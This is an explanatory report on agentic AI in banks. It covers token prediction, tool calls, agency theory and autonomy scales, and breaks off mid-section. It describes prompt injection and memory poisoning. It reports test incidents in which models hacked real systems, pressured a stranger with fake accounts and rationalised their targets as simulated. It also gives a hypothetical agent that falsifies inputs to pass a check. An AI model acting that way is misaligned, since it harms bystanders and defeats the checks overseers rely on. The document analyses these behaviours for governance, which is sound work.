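# Agent-like behaviour in generative AI and the governance of regulated firms

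## How a text generator becomes a system that acts inside a regulated firm

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images or other content after training on very large collections of existing material. The best-known generative models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, such a model only produces text, but software developers can connect it to databases, email and payment systems so that its text triggers a search, an email or a transfer of money. They call the combination an AI agent.

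Banks, insurers and brokers are using AI agents. These firms need a regulator's permission to do business, and they must show the regulator how they control their business. Most of the rules they follow date from when staff made the decisions and computer models did not change after approval. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published *The Mills Review*, on AI in retail finance. According to the review, firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and the risk is shifting from harm within a single firm towards harm across the whole financial system.

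### Producing text one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given a run of tokens, the model estimates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. If the text so far is "The customer has missed two", the model might give "payments" a probability of 0.7 and "instalments" 0.15, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Ordinary software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A one-page letter takes several hundred rounds. The software usually picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same input can produce different text each time.

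The probabilities come from training. Developers start with a model whose parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, have random values. The model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. After this training, the model continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "How do I ask for a payment holiday?", it may produce five more questions, because web pages often list questions together.

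Developers train a text generator further on instructions paired with good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In the glossary of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes reinforcement learning as a method in which an algorithm chooses an action and receives feedback, perhaps from a human. For a language model, the action is an answer. The model produces several answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The same training can make a model produce requests to other software in a format that the software can process.

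After training, the model still computes next-token probabilities. Training makes a relevant answer very likely, but other answers remain possible. The FSB and most of the field call some of these answers "hallucinations", meaning output that seems confident but is inaccurate or nonsensical.

### An invented example: payment difficulty

One example will serve throughout, and it is invented. A retail bank runs an AI agent for customers who have trouble keeping up with their loan payments. The agent handles 10,000 cases a month, and each case has eight steps:

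1. read the customer's message
2. look up the customer's accounts
3. assess the customer's circumstances
4. call an affordability score
5. choose a repayment plan
6. suspend fees, or refer the case to collections
7. write to the customer
8. schedule a follow-up

That makes 80,000 steps a month. Suppose each step goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 7.7% of cases (1 − 0.99⁸) would then have at least one error, which is some 770 customers a month. Real errors are not independent, since a misreading at step 1 can cause errors in every later step up to the letter at step 7. Real agents may also take many more than eight steps. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them.

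### The agent cycle

Around the model sits ordinary software, the scaffold, which feeds the model information, runs the actions it asks for and returns the results. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes the work of such a system as a cycle. The system starts from a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools, takes in the results and revises its approach. (Whether this makes it "really" an agent is a separate question.)

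Suppose a customer writes that she lost her job in March and cannot make this month's payment. The bank's staff have already set the goal of bringing each case to an outcome that the bank's policy allows. When the message arrives, the scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive and its only source of information about this customer. The context contains the goal, the bank's instructions, the customer's message and a description of each available tool.

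The model's first output could then be a letter, but at this point it is more likely to be a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, here the account search and the customer's number. The model has no connection to the database, so the scaffold checks the request, runs the search with conventional code and adds the result to the context: one loan, one missed payment and £300 a month left after essential spending. The model runs again on the longer text, and its next output may be a call to the affordability score. No programmer set the order of steps for this customer in advance. If the search had returned an error, the model might have tried again or called a different tool.

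The cycle stops when the model produces an answer without calling another tool, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The bank can also set the system to stop and hand the case to an employee.

A flexible order of steps helps when customers' problems vary, but it can also cause errors. The FSB describes an institution that pairs an agent with a language model for a short, well-defined set of operational tasks. Because the model's output is probabilistic, the agent could still duplicate a task, take tasks in the wrong order or attempt something outside its range. At the invented bank, the agent could produce a letter promising a plan before the affordability score has come back. The FSB's institution keeps its agent away from financial transactions until it has done more testing.

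### Instructions, memory and permissions

System instructions are text that the firm puts into the context on every run, such as the policy on fees, the tone of letters and the cases that need a human. Like any other text in the context, they change which tokens are probable. An instruction never to refer a bereaved customer to collections makes such a referral unlikely but does not block it. The customer's message sits in the same context as the instructions, which makes possible what the FSB and security specialists call prompt injection, where an attacker puts malicious content into a prompt to influence the model and get round its safeguards.

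Memory is a store that the scaffold writes to and reads from, because the model itself keeps nothing from one run to the next. An agent that deals with a customer in September can therefore draw on what she wrote in June. False entries persist in the same way, and the FSB warns of "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants malicious data in an agent's knowledge base and so influences its behaviour over time.

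Permissions limit which tools the agent can use, on whose accounts and up to what amount. The scaffold and the bank's other systems enforce them, so they hold whatever text the model produces. If the agent's credentials do not cover writing off a debt, a tool call to write one off fails. The most detailed account of permissions from inside a bank is JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, which the bank sent to the FSB in July 2026. It recommends that firms consider giving an agent only the access its approved purpose needs. For riskier agents, it recommends checking each action at the moment of execution, because an agent's behaviour may not be fully fixed when the firm builds it. Some actions would be prohibited, and others would need approval from one or two people. The bank would also keep records of tool calls, memory access and authorisation decisions, in enough detail to reconstruct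 who authorised what.

Under this scheme, the payment agent could read only the accounts of the customer in the case, suspend fees up to a set sum, and refer customers to collections only with an employee's approval. The framework JPMorgan Chase describes is still being developed, and the bank concedes that many of these practices are at an early stage and that firms apply them unevenly. The bank also has an interest in the outcome, since it asks the FSB to avoid fixed technical requirements.

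### A fixed rule, a statistical score and an agent

Banks automated decisions about customers long before language models existed. The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as sending a standard warning letter to any customer who misses two payments in a row. A programmer wrote the rule, an auditor can read it, and the same facts always give the same result. But the rule works badly for customers its author did not think of, such as someone who missed two payments because she was in hospital and still gets the warning letter.

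According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a statistical model is trained on old records with known outcomes, and its parameters are adjusted until it reliably reproduces those outcomes. Logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, adds up weighted facts into a number z and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The invented bank's affordability score uses this method to estimate the chance that a customer will fail to keep up a given plan, with z = −1 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.002 × (pounds left over each month). A customer with two missed payments and £300 left over has z = 0 and a probability of 50%. With £800 left over, the probability falls to 27%.

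Scoring models can be far more complicated than this. The FSB describes a lender whose model uses hundreds of features in ways that its staff cannot fully trace. The lender responds by removing features that correlate with characteristics it is not allowed to use, and by running the older model alongside as a check. These measures are possible because a scoring model always outputs a number, which staff can compare with what later happened to thousands of borrowers.

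An AI agent takes in free text and produces a sequence of actions, some of which are free-text letters, so there is no single number to compare with the outcome. It can also include the older methods. In the payment example, step 4 is a statistical score, and the suspension of fees at step 6 may follow a fixed rule. The bank may have tested both and found them sound, but tests of the score alone would not detect that the model had given it a wrong input. If the model enters £800 where the accounts show £300, the score returns 27%, which is correct for those inputs, and the customer gets a plan that she has an even chance of failing.

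Generative AI can also help write the fixed rules that a system follows. The FSB reports on a large international bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to catch them, which the bank's fraud analysts review before use. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. The FSB credits the agent with helping, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall it caused. The arrangement is easy to supervise because the bank applies reviewed rules to customers' payments rather than letting the agent act on them directly.

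### What the firm owes its regulator

Details differ between countries, but the outline is much the same. In Britain, for example, a firm first needs permission, which covers particular activities. If a bank's agent goes beyond repayment plans and recommends investments, the bank may be acting without permission. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) lists authorisation, outsourcing, governance and accountability among the matters that need careful analysis when firms deploy agents.

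Britain's senior managers regime also requires the firm to name executives who are personally responsible for particular areas of the business. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator would apply the regime to agentic AI (Reuters, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). So an executive at the invented bank is responsible for the payment agent, including for letters sent without an employee reading them first.

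A regulator also expects a firm to provide evidence of its controls, through written policies, test results and records of what happened. Many firms organise this work in what the FSB and others call three lines of defence: the business unit assesses the risks of its own system, a separate risk function challenges that assessment, and auditors check both. For the payment agent, the evidence would have to include the tool calls and their results, because the final letter alone would not show why one customer had fees suspended and another was referred to collections.

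Last, the firm must treat customers fairly. Britain's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and Rusu told Reuters that the FCA would apply it to agents. Even a courteous, accurate letter would be hard to defend if it put a customer on a plan she could not afford. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, has since set out expectations for financial firms, and for technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic products in the sector.

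### How many firms use agents

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026, and 52% of them reported active adoption of agentic AI. That includes the 29% that were still running pilots, while only 23% had gone beyond a pilot. Firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, and 37% of them had fewer than 50 employees, so the overall figure is a poor guide to adoption at large banks. Reported adoption was 45% among traditional institutions and 57% among financial technology companies.

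Later figures are higher. The fourth British survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England ran jointly with the FCA, appeared in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the survey's full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly for office productivity and coding, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems to conflict with this. According to Banking Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The two surveys almost certainly define autonomy differently. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption for a similar reason, the lack of a clear definition.

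The British survey is more useful here because it covers what the agents do. According to DIGIT, 16% of the firms used agents for automated customer communication, and 34% either did so or planned to. At most 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The invented bank, whose agent chooses repayment plans for 10,000 people a month, gives its agent more sensitive work than nearly all of these firms do.

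## What it means for a generative model to simulate an agent

The agent cycle lets a text generator work towards a goal over many steps, whether or not anything in the system has that goal. Whether something does affects which failures a bank should prepare for. The system may fail like a spreadsheet with a bad formula, which keeps giving wrong numbers until someone corrects it, or like an employee who looks for a way round a rule that stops her meeting a target. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which a language model resembles more. Some of their accounts explain where agent-like behaviour comes from, and others offer a test that a system can pass or fail.

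### How prediction produces characters

The people who wrote a model's training text had different beliefs and goals. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can predict such text well only if it tracks what kind of person is probably writing. He claims that a model predicting the next token sometimes infers a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, or of people the text mentions. He also claims that this representation shapes what the model generates, much as a person's intentions shape what they write.

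To show the effect on a small scale, Andreas invented an encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A. Another third believe a second set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who is not identified in it.

Suppose A and B are equally large and have no statement in common. An author who believes only A writes an A statement every time, and an author who believes everything writes one half the time. After a single A statement, the probability that the author believes only A rises from 1/3 to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. After four in a row it is 1/(1 + 1/16), or 94%. A good prediction of the next statement weighs each kind of author, a, by these probabilities:

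P(next | text) = Σₐ P(next | a, text) × P(a | text)

Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling who wrote them. Halfway through an article, a simple statistical model could predict the author's type from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set those numbers at the start to their average for type A authors, the network produced type A text 89% of the time. The network as a whole gave no consistent account of its toy world, because its articles contradicted one another. Andreas concludes that the network was not an agent, but that a user could easily make it act like one.

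Andreas describes a similar result from an earlier experiment with real text, which is messier. Other researchers had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single number inside the network tracked whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and forcing that number up or down changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Both networks are tiny by current standards, and the tone of a review is much simpler than a plan. The experiments support the idea that a model's representation of a writer can influence its output, but they provide little evidence about how complete that representation is in the model behind a bank's agent.

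*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats a chatbot as a model playing a character. Hidden text at the start of the context describes the character, usually a helpful and polite assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. Words such as "believes" and "wants" apply to the character, so people can use them without supposing that the underlying model has beliefs or wants. The character can change as the conversation grows, so a user can steer it, deliberately or not, towards a role its designers never intended.

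The term "role play" is slightly misleading because it suggests an actor who has learned one part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues therefore borrow a second picture from a 2022 internet forum essay. In this picture, the model is a simulator that can generate any number of characters, and at each moment many of them fit the text so far. The simulator itself has neither real nor simulated goals.

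The game of 20 questions illustrates this. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. Each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones, because the chatbot doesn't choose an object and keep to it. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well.

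The payment agent's explanations may work the same way. If an auditor asks twice why a customer got a six-month plan, the agent may give two different reasons that both fit the file. Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy remedy for the game: have the chatbot write down its object in hidden notes at the start. A bank could make the agent record a reason before it acts. That would fix the reason in advance, but it wouldn't prove that the reason produced the action.

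Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have had no training beyond next-token prediction. They say it is unclear how well their account fits a model after reinforcement learning, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Nearly all the models that firms use have had such training. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, it may tend to finish them whatever character the context describes.

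### Two tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, a way of talking about agents that avoids questions about their inner life. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the idea that we can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective. A chess player does this when she predicts a program's next move by asking which move would win, without knowing anything about its code.

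The stance is perhaps too easy to apply. One can describe a thermostat as trying to keep a room at 20°C, but this adds nothing to a plain account of its switch. Kenton and colleagues also want to exclude lucky accidents. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but nobody would say it is trying to, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their own definition is that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its chances of reaching the cheese are:

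- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the two probabilities for the cheese are swapped, a mouse that learns about the swap will go left, which shows that the prospect of cheese guided its choice. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have done just as well before the swap, but it would keep turning right afterwards. The test does not require anyone to look inside the mouse. An agent cannot respond to a change it cannot detect, so the test works only if the mouse learns about the swap.

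Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training would have produced a different system if actions had led to different outcomes, but the finished system, whose parameters no longer change, generally fails the test.

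*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure of Kenton and colleagues because it can find an agent in one description of a situation and none in another that is essentially the same. The procedure also assumes that some variables in the description stand for what an agent wants. The paper proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is by how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. A measure of degree seems better for AI agents, because one system may respond to some effects of its actions and ignore others.

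### A thermostat, a script, a chatbot and an agent

Suppose a bank's training department sets up a chatbot to play a trader who has received a confidential tip about a merger, so that new staff can practise talking him out of acting on it. The table compares this chatbot with a thermostat, with the fixed rule that sends a warning letter after two missed payments, and with the payment agent.

| System | Does a supposed goal help to predict it? | Does it adapt if its actions come to have different effects? |
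|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly. The switch explains everything. | No, but its designers would. |
| Warning-letter script | No. Anyone can read the rule. | No. It sends letters even if they make customers less likely to pay. |
| Chatbot playing a trader | Yes, for predicting the trader's lines. | Within the story, if the user describes the new effects. |
| Payment agent | Yes, for predicting its next step. | Possibly, if the new effects appear in its context. |

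The payment agent's parameters are fixed, like the thermostat's wiring. On a strict reading of Kenton and colleagues, the finished model is not an agent, because its rule for turning a context into an action never changes. But the context can describe what an action will do, and the model's next action may depend on that description, whereas a script can respond to it only if a programmer anticipated it.

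The bank can test this. Suppose suspending fees starts to leave a mark on customers' credit records. Staff could add this fact to the context in a set of test cases and count how often the agent still suspends fees. If it does so less often for customers who are about to apply for a mortgage, its choices respond to that effect. If nothing changes, the agent is ignoring the effect, however well its letters explain credit records. The bank would have to repeat the test for each effect it cares about.

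The chatbot in the training room and the payment agent could run on the same model. When the chatbot writes "I've bought 10,000 shares", no purchase takes place. If an engineer connected the chatbot to the bank's order system, it could place that order with a tool call, and the bank would own 10,000 shares bought on inside information.

### The argument that the model is "only simulating"

The simulator account can seem to offer firms some comfort. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

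1. The model only simulates an agent.
2. A simulation has no goals of its own.
3. A system with no goals of its own can fail only as a tool fails.
4. So the firm faces tool risk and no agent risk.

Tool risk here means wrong outputs and misuse, which a firm handles by testing the tool, training its users and fixing defects. Agent risk means that a system may reach a goal by steps that nobody chose or would have approved, including bypassing a control.

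A base model can fairly be described as only simulating an agent. That description is less secure for the models that firms use because, as Shanahan and colleagues note, further training may blur the line between the simulator and its characters. Whether a simulation has goals of its own depends on what "its own" means. Shanahan and colleagues would say it has none, because in their view a chatbot acts, but not for itself. Andreas would add that the model can still represent someone's goal, and that this representation can control the output.

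The argument fails at its third step, because a system can produce a harmful plan without having a goal of its own. The invented bank supplies the goal, which is to bring every case to an outcome its policy allows, and the model generates steps that plausibly lead there. Suppose the affordability score rules out the plan the agent has chosen. One plausible next step is to choose a cheaper plan. Another is to enter a lower figure for the customer's essential spending and rerun the score until the plan passes. The second step defeats the control, and the model can generate it without greed or ambition, because it only has to be a likely continuation of a text about getting a case closed.

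Simulating an agent also does not make the effects any less real. A flight simulator burns no fuel because nothing connects it to an aircraft. If engineers connected its controls to a real aircraft, the flight would be real, whatever the software was originally for. In an AI agent, the scaffold provides this connection by linking the model's output to real systems. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can cause real harm through role play, and that knowing it was playing a part would be little consolation to someone who had lost money to it.

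A defender of the argument might answer that entering false spending figures is a defect, and that defects are tool risk. Tests of the affordability score would miss the false figures, as they would miss any wrong input, and tests of the agent's letters might also find nothing. The bank would have to look for sequences of permitted steps that together produce a forbidden result, and expect new ones to appear. If it does this, it can safely call the system a tool.

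### When models treated real people as simulated

In 2026 several AI models attacked real computer systems during tests while their output described the targets as part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Across these cases, Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real and were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

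A further incident happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Its output called the maintainer a "persona". AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and notes that the public does not have access to models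 under these conditions.

The model may simply have been mistaken about the facts. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers edited this summary, first removing misleading words such as "persona" and then adding clarifications which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program invented the results of its tool calls so that nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In separate trials, they stopped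 the task and asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. The number fell, to 3 of 25, only when they also added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack. With so few trials, the underlying rate after the ban could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

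Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, a later Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, never continued.

Under the causal test, the replay suggests that the conduct of Mythos 5 responded to some effects and not to others. Its answers to the direct questions indicate that it could use the information in the summary, but its actions stayed the same when the summary included the fact that a real person would suffer. Obstacles to the task did make a difference. In a second study, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises. Where Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, while Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. The attack by Mythos 5 therefore looks goal-directed with respect to finishing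 the exercise, and nearly unaffected by the harm to the stranger.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that allowed the model to complete its task, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the summary described an attack already under way, and language models tend to continue the text they are given.

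Models also differed widely in the second study. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four others did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's later models had low rates, but they often noted that their conduct might be under test, and they may behave worse when nothing suggests a test.

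All of Järviniemi and colleagues' evidence here comes from hacking exercises, so it doesn't imply that 60% of payment agents would falsify spending figures. But the distinction between what a model says about a situation and what it does in it also applies at a bank. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real, showed signs that a model thought it was in a simulation. A payment agent that treats a customer as a test case could still suspend her fees or send her to collections.

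### What the simulation account still explains

The simulation account is a poor reason to relax controls, but it remains a good guide to how an agent's behaviour will vary, for example with framing. In the replay, 16 facts about the maintainer had no visible effect on Mythos 5, but one direct prohibition stopped most attacks. Wording also affected the models' answers. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether an attack would harm a real person, a clear gap between answers and conduct remained in only three models. A bank that tests its agent with one version of the instructions has therefore learned only how the agent behaves under that version. The same model may also treat a customer who writes in legal language differently from one who writes as if to a friend.

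Because an agent lacks a stable character, what it says about its own behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do. Managers often learn what to expect from a new employee by talking to her, and they may do the same with an agent if they think of it as an employee. But an agent's statement that it would never refer a bereaved customer to collections is just more generated text. Mythos 5 gave the right answers about its target and attacked anyway. Records of what an agent did in realistic cases are much better evidence, provided the cases don't look like tests.

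When a model confidently states something false, which is a common failure, Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating the same reply many times. If the replies differ widely, the model is making things up. If they repeat the same falsehood, the model probably learned it in training, as when a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final names France as the reigning champions. A model playing a deceptive character may also be consistent, but it has to tell people different things depending on what each already knows. Asking the same question in the role of several customers can expose this. For example, bank staff could question the payment agent as a customer who knows the hardship policy and as one who doesn't, then compare what it says about suspending fees.

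## Autonomy: what it is and how to grade it

Autonomy is the extent to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person deciding or approving each one. The damage an agent can do depends partly on how much it does before a person checks its work. People also use "autonomy" loosely to mean automation, capability or authority, and a firm that confuses these can end up controlling the wrong thing.

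### Automation, capability and authority

Automation means that a machine does work a person used to do. The bank's warning-letter script is fully automated, since it sends letters all month without approval. But it chooses nothing, whereas the payment agent chooses its next step.

Capability is what a system can do if allowed. A model might be able to handle a whole hardship case while the bank uses it only to suggest wording to an employee. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the opposite case, a highly autonomous agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can do very little because its only tool is a calculator.

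Authority is what the firm's permissions allow the system to do. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose lead author once ran the US regulator of national banks, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) compare two systems. One is a fully autonomous agent that can only read records. The other drafts wire transfers, which a person approves with one click. Judged only by the actions they can take, the autonomous agent is safer. Hsu and colleagues therefore record authority separately from autonomy, in twelve classes of action from reading data to creating further agents. They rate messages to customers as hard to reverse, and the payment agent sends one in every case.

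### Three official definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of AI many governments have borrowed, describes AI systems as varying "in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had deliberately dropped "operate with varying levels" from its own text because readers might have misread it as describing a single system whose autonomy changes over time. That description often fits AI agents, however, since a bank can change an agent's autonomy in an afternoon by editing its settings.

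The EU's phrase sets a low threshold and provides no scale. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count a system as independent enough if a person enters the inputs and the system generates an output that nobody specified exactly. The payment agent and the chatbot that plays a trader easily meet this threshold. The definition separately excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so the warning-letter script falls outside the Act. The Commission tells providers to consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight, but not how to measure that level.

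In its 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government linked autonomy to responsibility, which is hard to assign when a system makes decisions "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human". This description is closer to a regulated firm's problem, but "express intent" is ambiguous. The bank's staff intend the payment agent to suspend fees for people in difficulty, yet nobody intended it to suspend this customer's fees today. The government deliberately avoided a rigid definition of autonomy and left regulators to interpret the term in their own fields.

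*Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory and industry texts and found that legal definitions tend to confuse what a model can do with how developers have built the agent around it. Jego also criticises these definitions for treating autonomy as a single scale. The two grading schemes below differ on that point.

### Grading by the person's role

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role.

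| Level and user's role | Who does what | What the user can do | The payment agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs. The agent helps on request. | Control everything | An employee runs the case and asks for a summary of the customer's message. |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel. | Edit the agent's work or take it over | The agent checks the accounts while an employee assesses the customer's circumstances. |
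| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice. | Comment, pause the work and request changes | The agent drafts a plan, asks an employee about it and revises it. |
| 4. Approver | The agent does the work but stops at obstacles and consequential actions. | Approve, refuse or supply something missing, such as a password | The agent finishes most cases alone. An employee approves referrals to collections. |
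| 5. Observer | The agent does everything and works around obstacles. | Read the logs or switch the agent off | The agent also makes the referrals. |

The bank's agent is at level 4 because it chooses plans, suspends fees and sends letters by itself, but needs an employee's approval to refer anyone to collections.

The grade is less certain than it looks, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is arguably the customer. She supplies facts and can object to a plan by writing back, which makes her something like a consultant, at level 3. Their scheme fits a programmer who both uses and supervises an agent better than it fits a bank, where the customer and the supervisor are different people. A grade meant to assess oversight should be based on the employee's role.

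Level 4 is also very broad, because an employee counts as an approver whether they approve 50 referrals a month or all 10,000 letters.

### Grading on four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They call the person or people who direct the agent its principal. The table gives shortened versions of three of their scales.

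| Grade | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over at any time | One goal, but a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several different kinds of task |
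| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most kinds of human mental work |
| 5 | All tasks, with no oversight | Creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human mental work |

Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings. An agent that can only observe scores 0. Any other agent gets 1, 2 or 3 points for the size of its impact. It gets no extra points if it acts in a simulation, one if it affects the world only through people, and two if it acts on physical objects directly. A robot with complete control of a physical environment therefore scores 3 + 2 = 5.

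The payment agent gets 3 for autonomy, because an employee keeps the most serious decision. It gets 3 for goal complexity, since it splits "resolve this case" into smaller jobs and does them more or less in order, and 2 for generality, since all its work concerns missed payments. (The underlying model could do far more, but the bank has given it only these tools.)

Efficacy is harder to grade. A repayment plan has a lasting effect, which suggests 2 for impact. But the agent changes records in a bank's computers, which are neither a simulation nor physical objects, and it does so without a person in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had much the same problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model connected to software tools. They treated it as acting mainly through people and gave it 3. By that precedent the payment agent also gets 3, though a bank that considers a wrongly suspended fee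 a direct effect could defend 4.

So the agent is at the second-highest level of Feng and colleagues' scheme and in the middle of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale. The schemes disagree because Feng and colleagues consider how a person takes part, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider how much of the work, and which decisions, that person keeps.

The five roles and the four grades could diverge further if the bank raised the limit on fee suspensions from £50 to £5,000. The employee's role would stay the same and the agent would remain at level 4, but its efficacy could rise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples show how much a single grade for autonomy can leave out. They give 3 for autonomy to both Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy because the worst it can do is lose a game. A bank needs the four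 grades to decide how closely to watch an agent, while the five roles are more useful for writing down what its employees are supposed to do.

### Why long chains of action are harder to govern

If each step of a case goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

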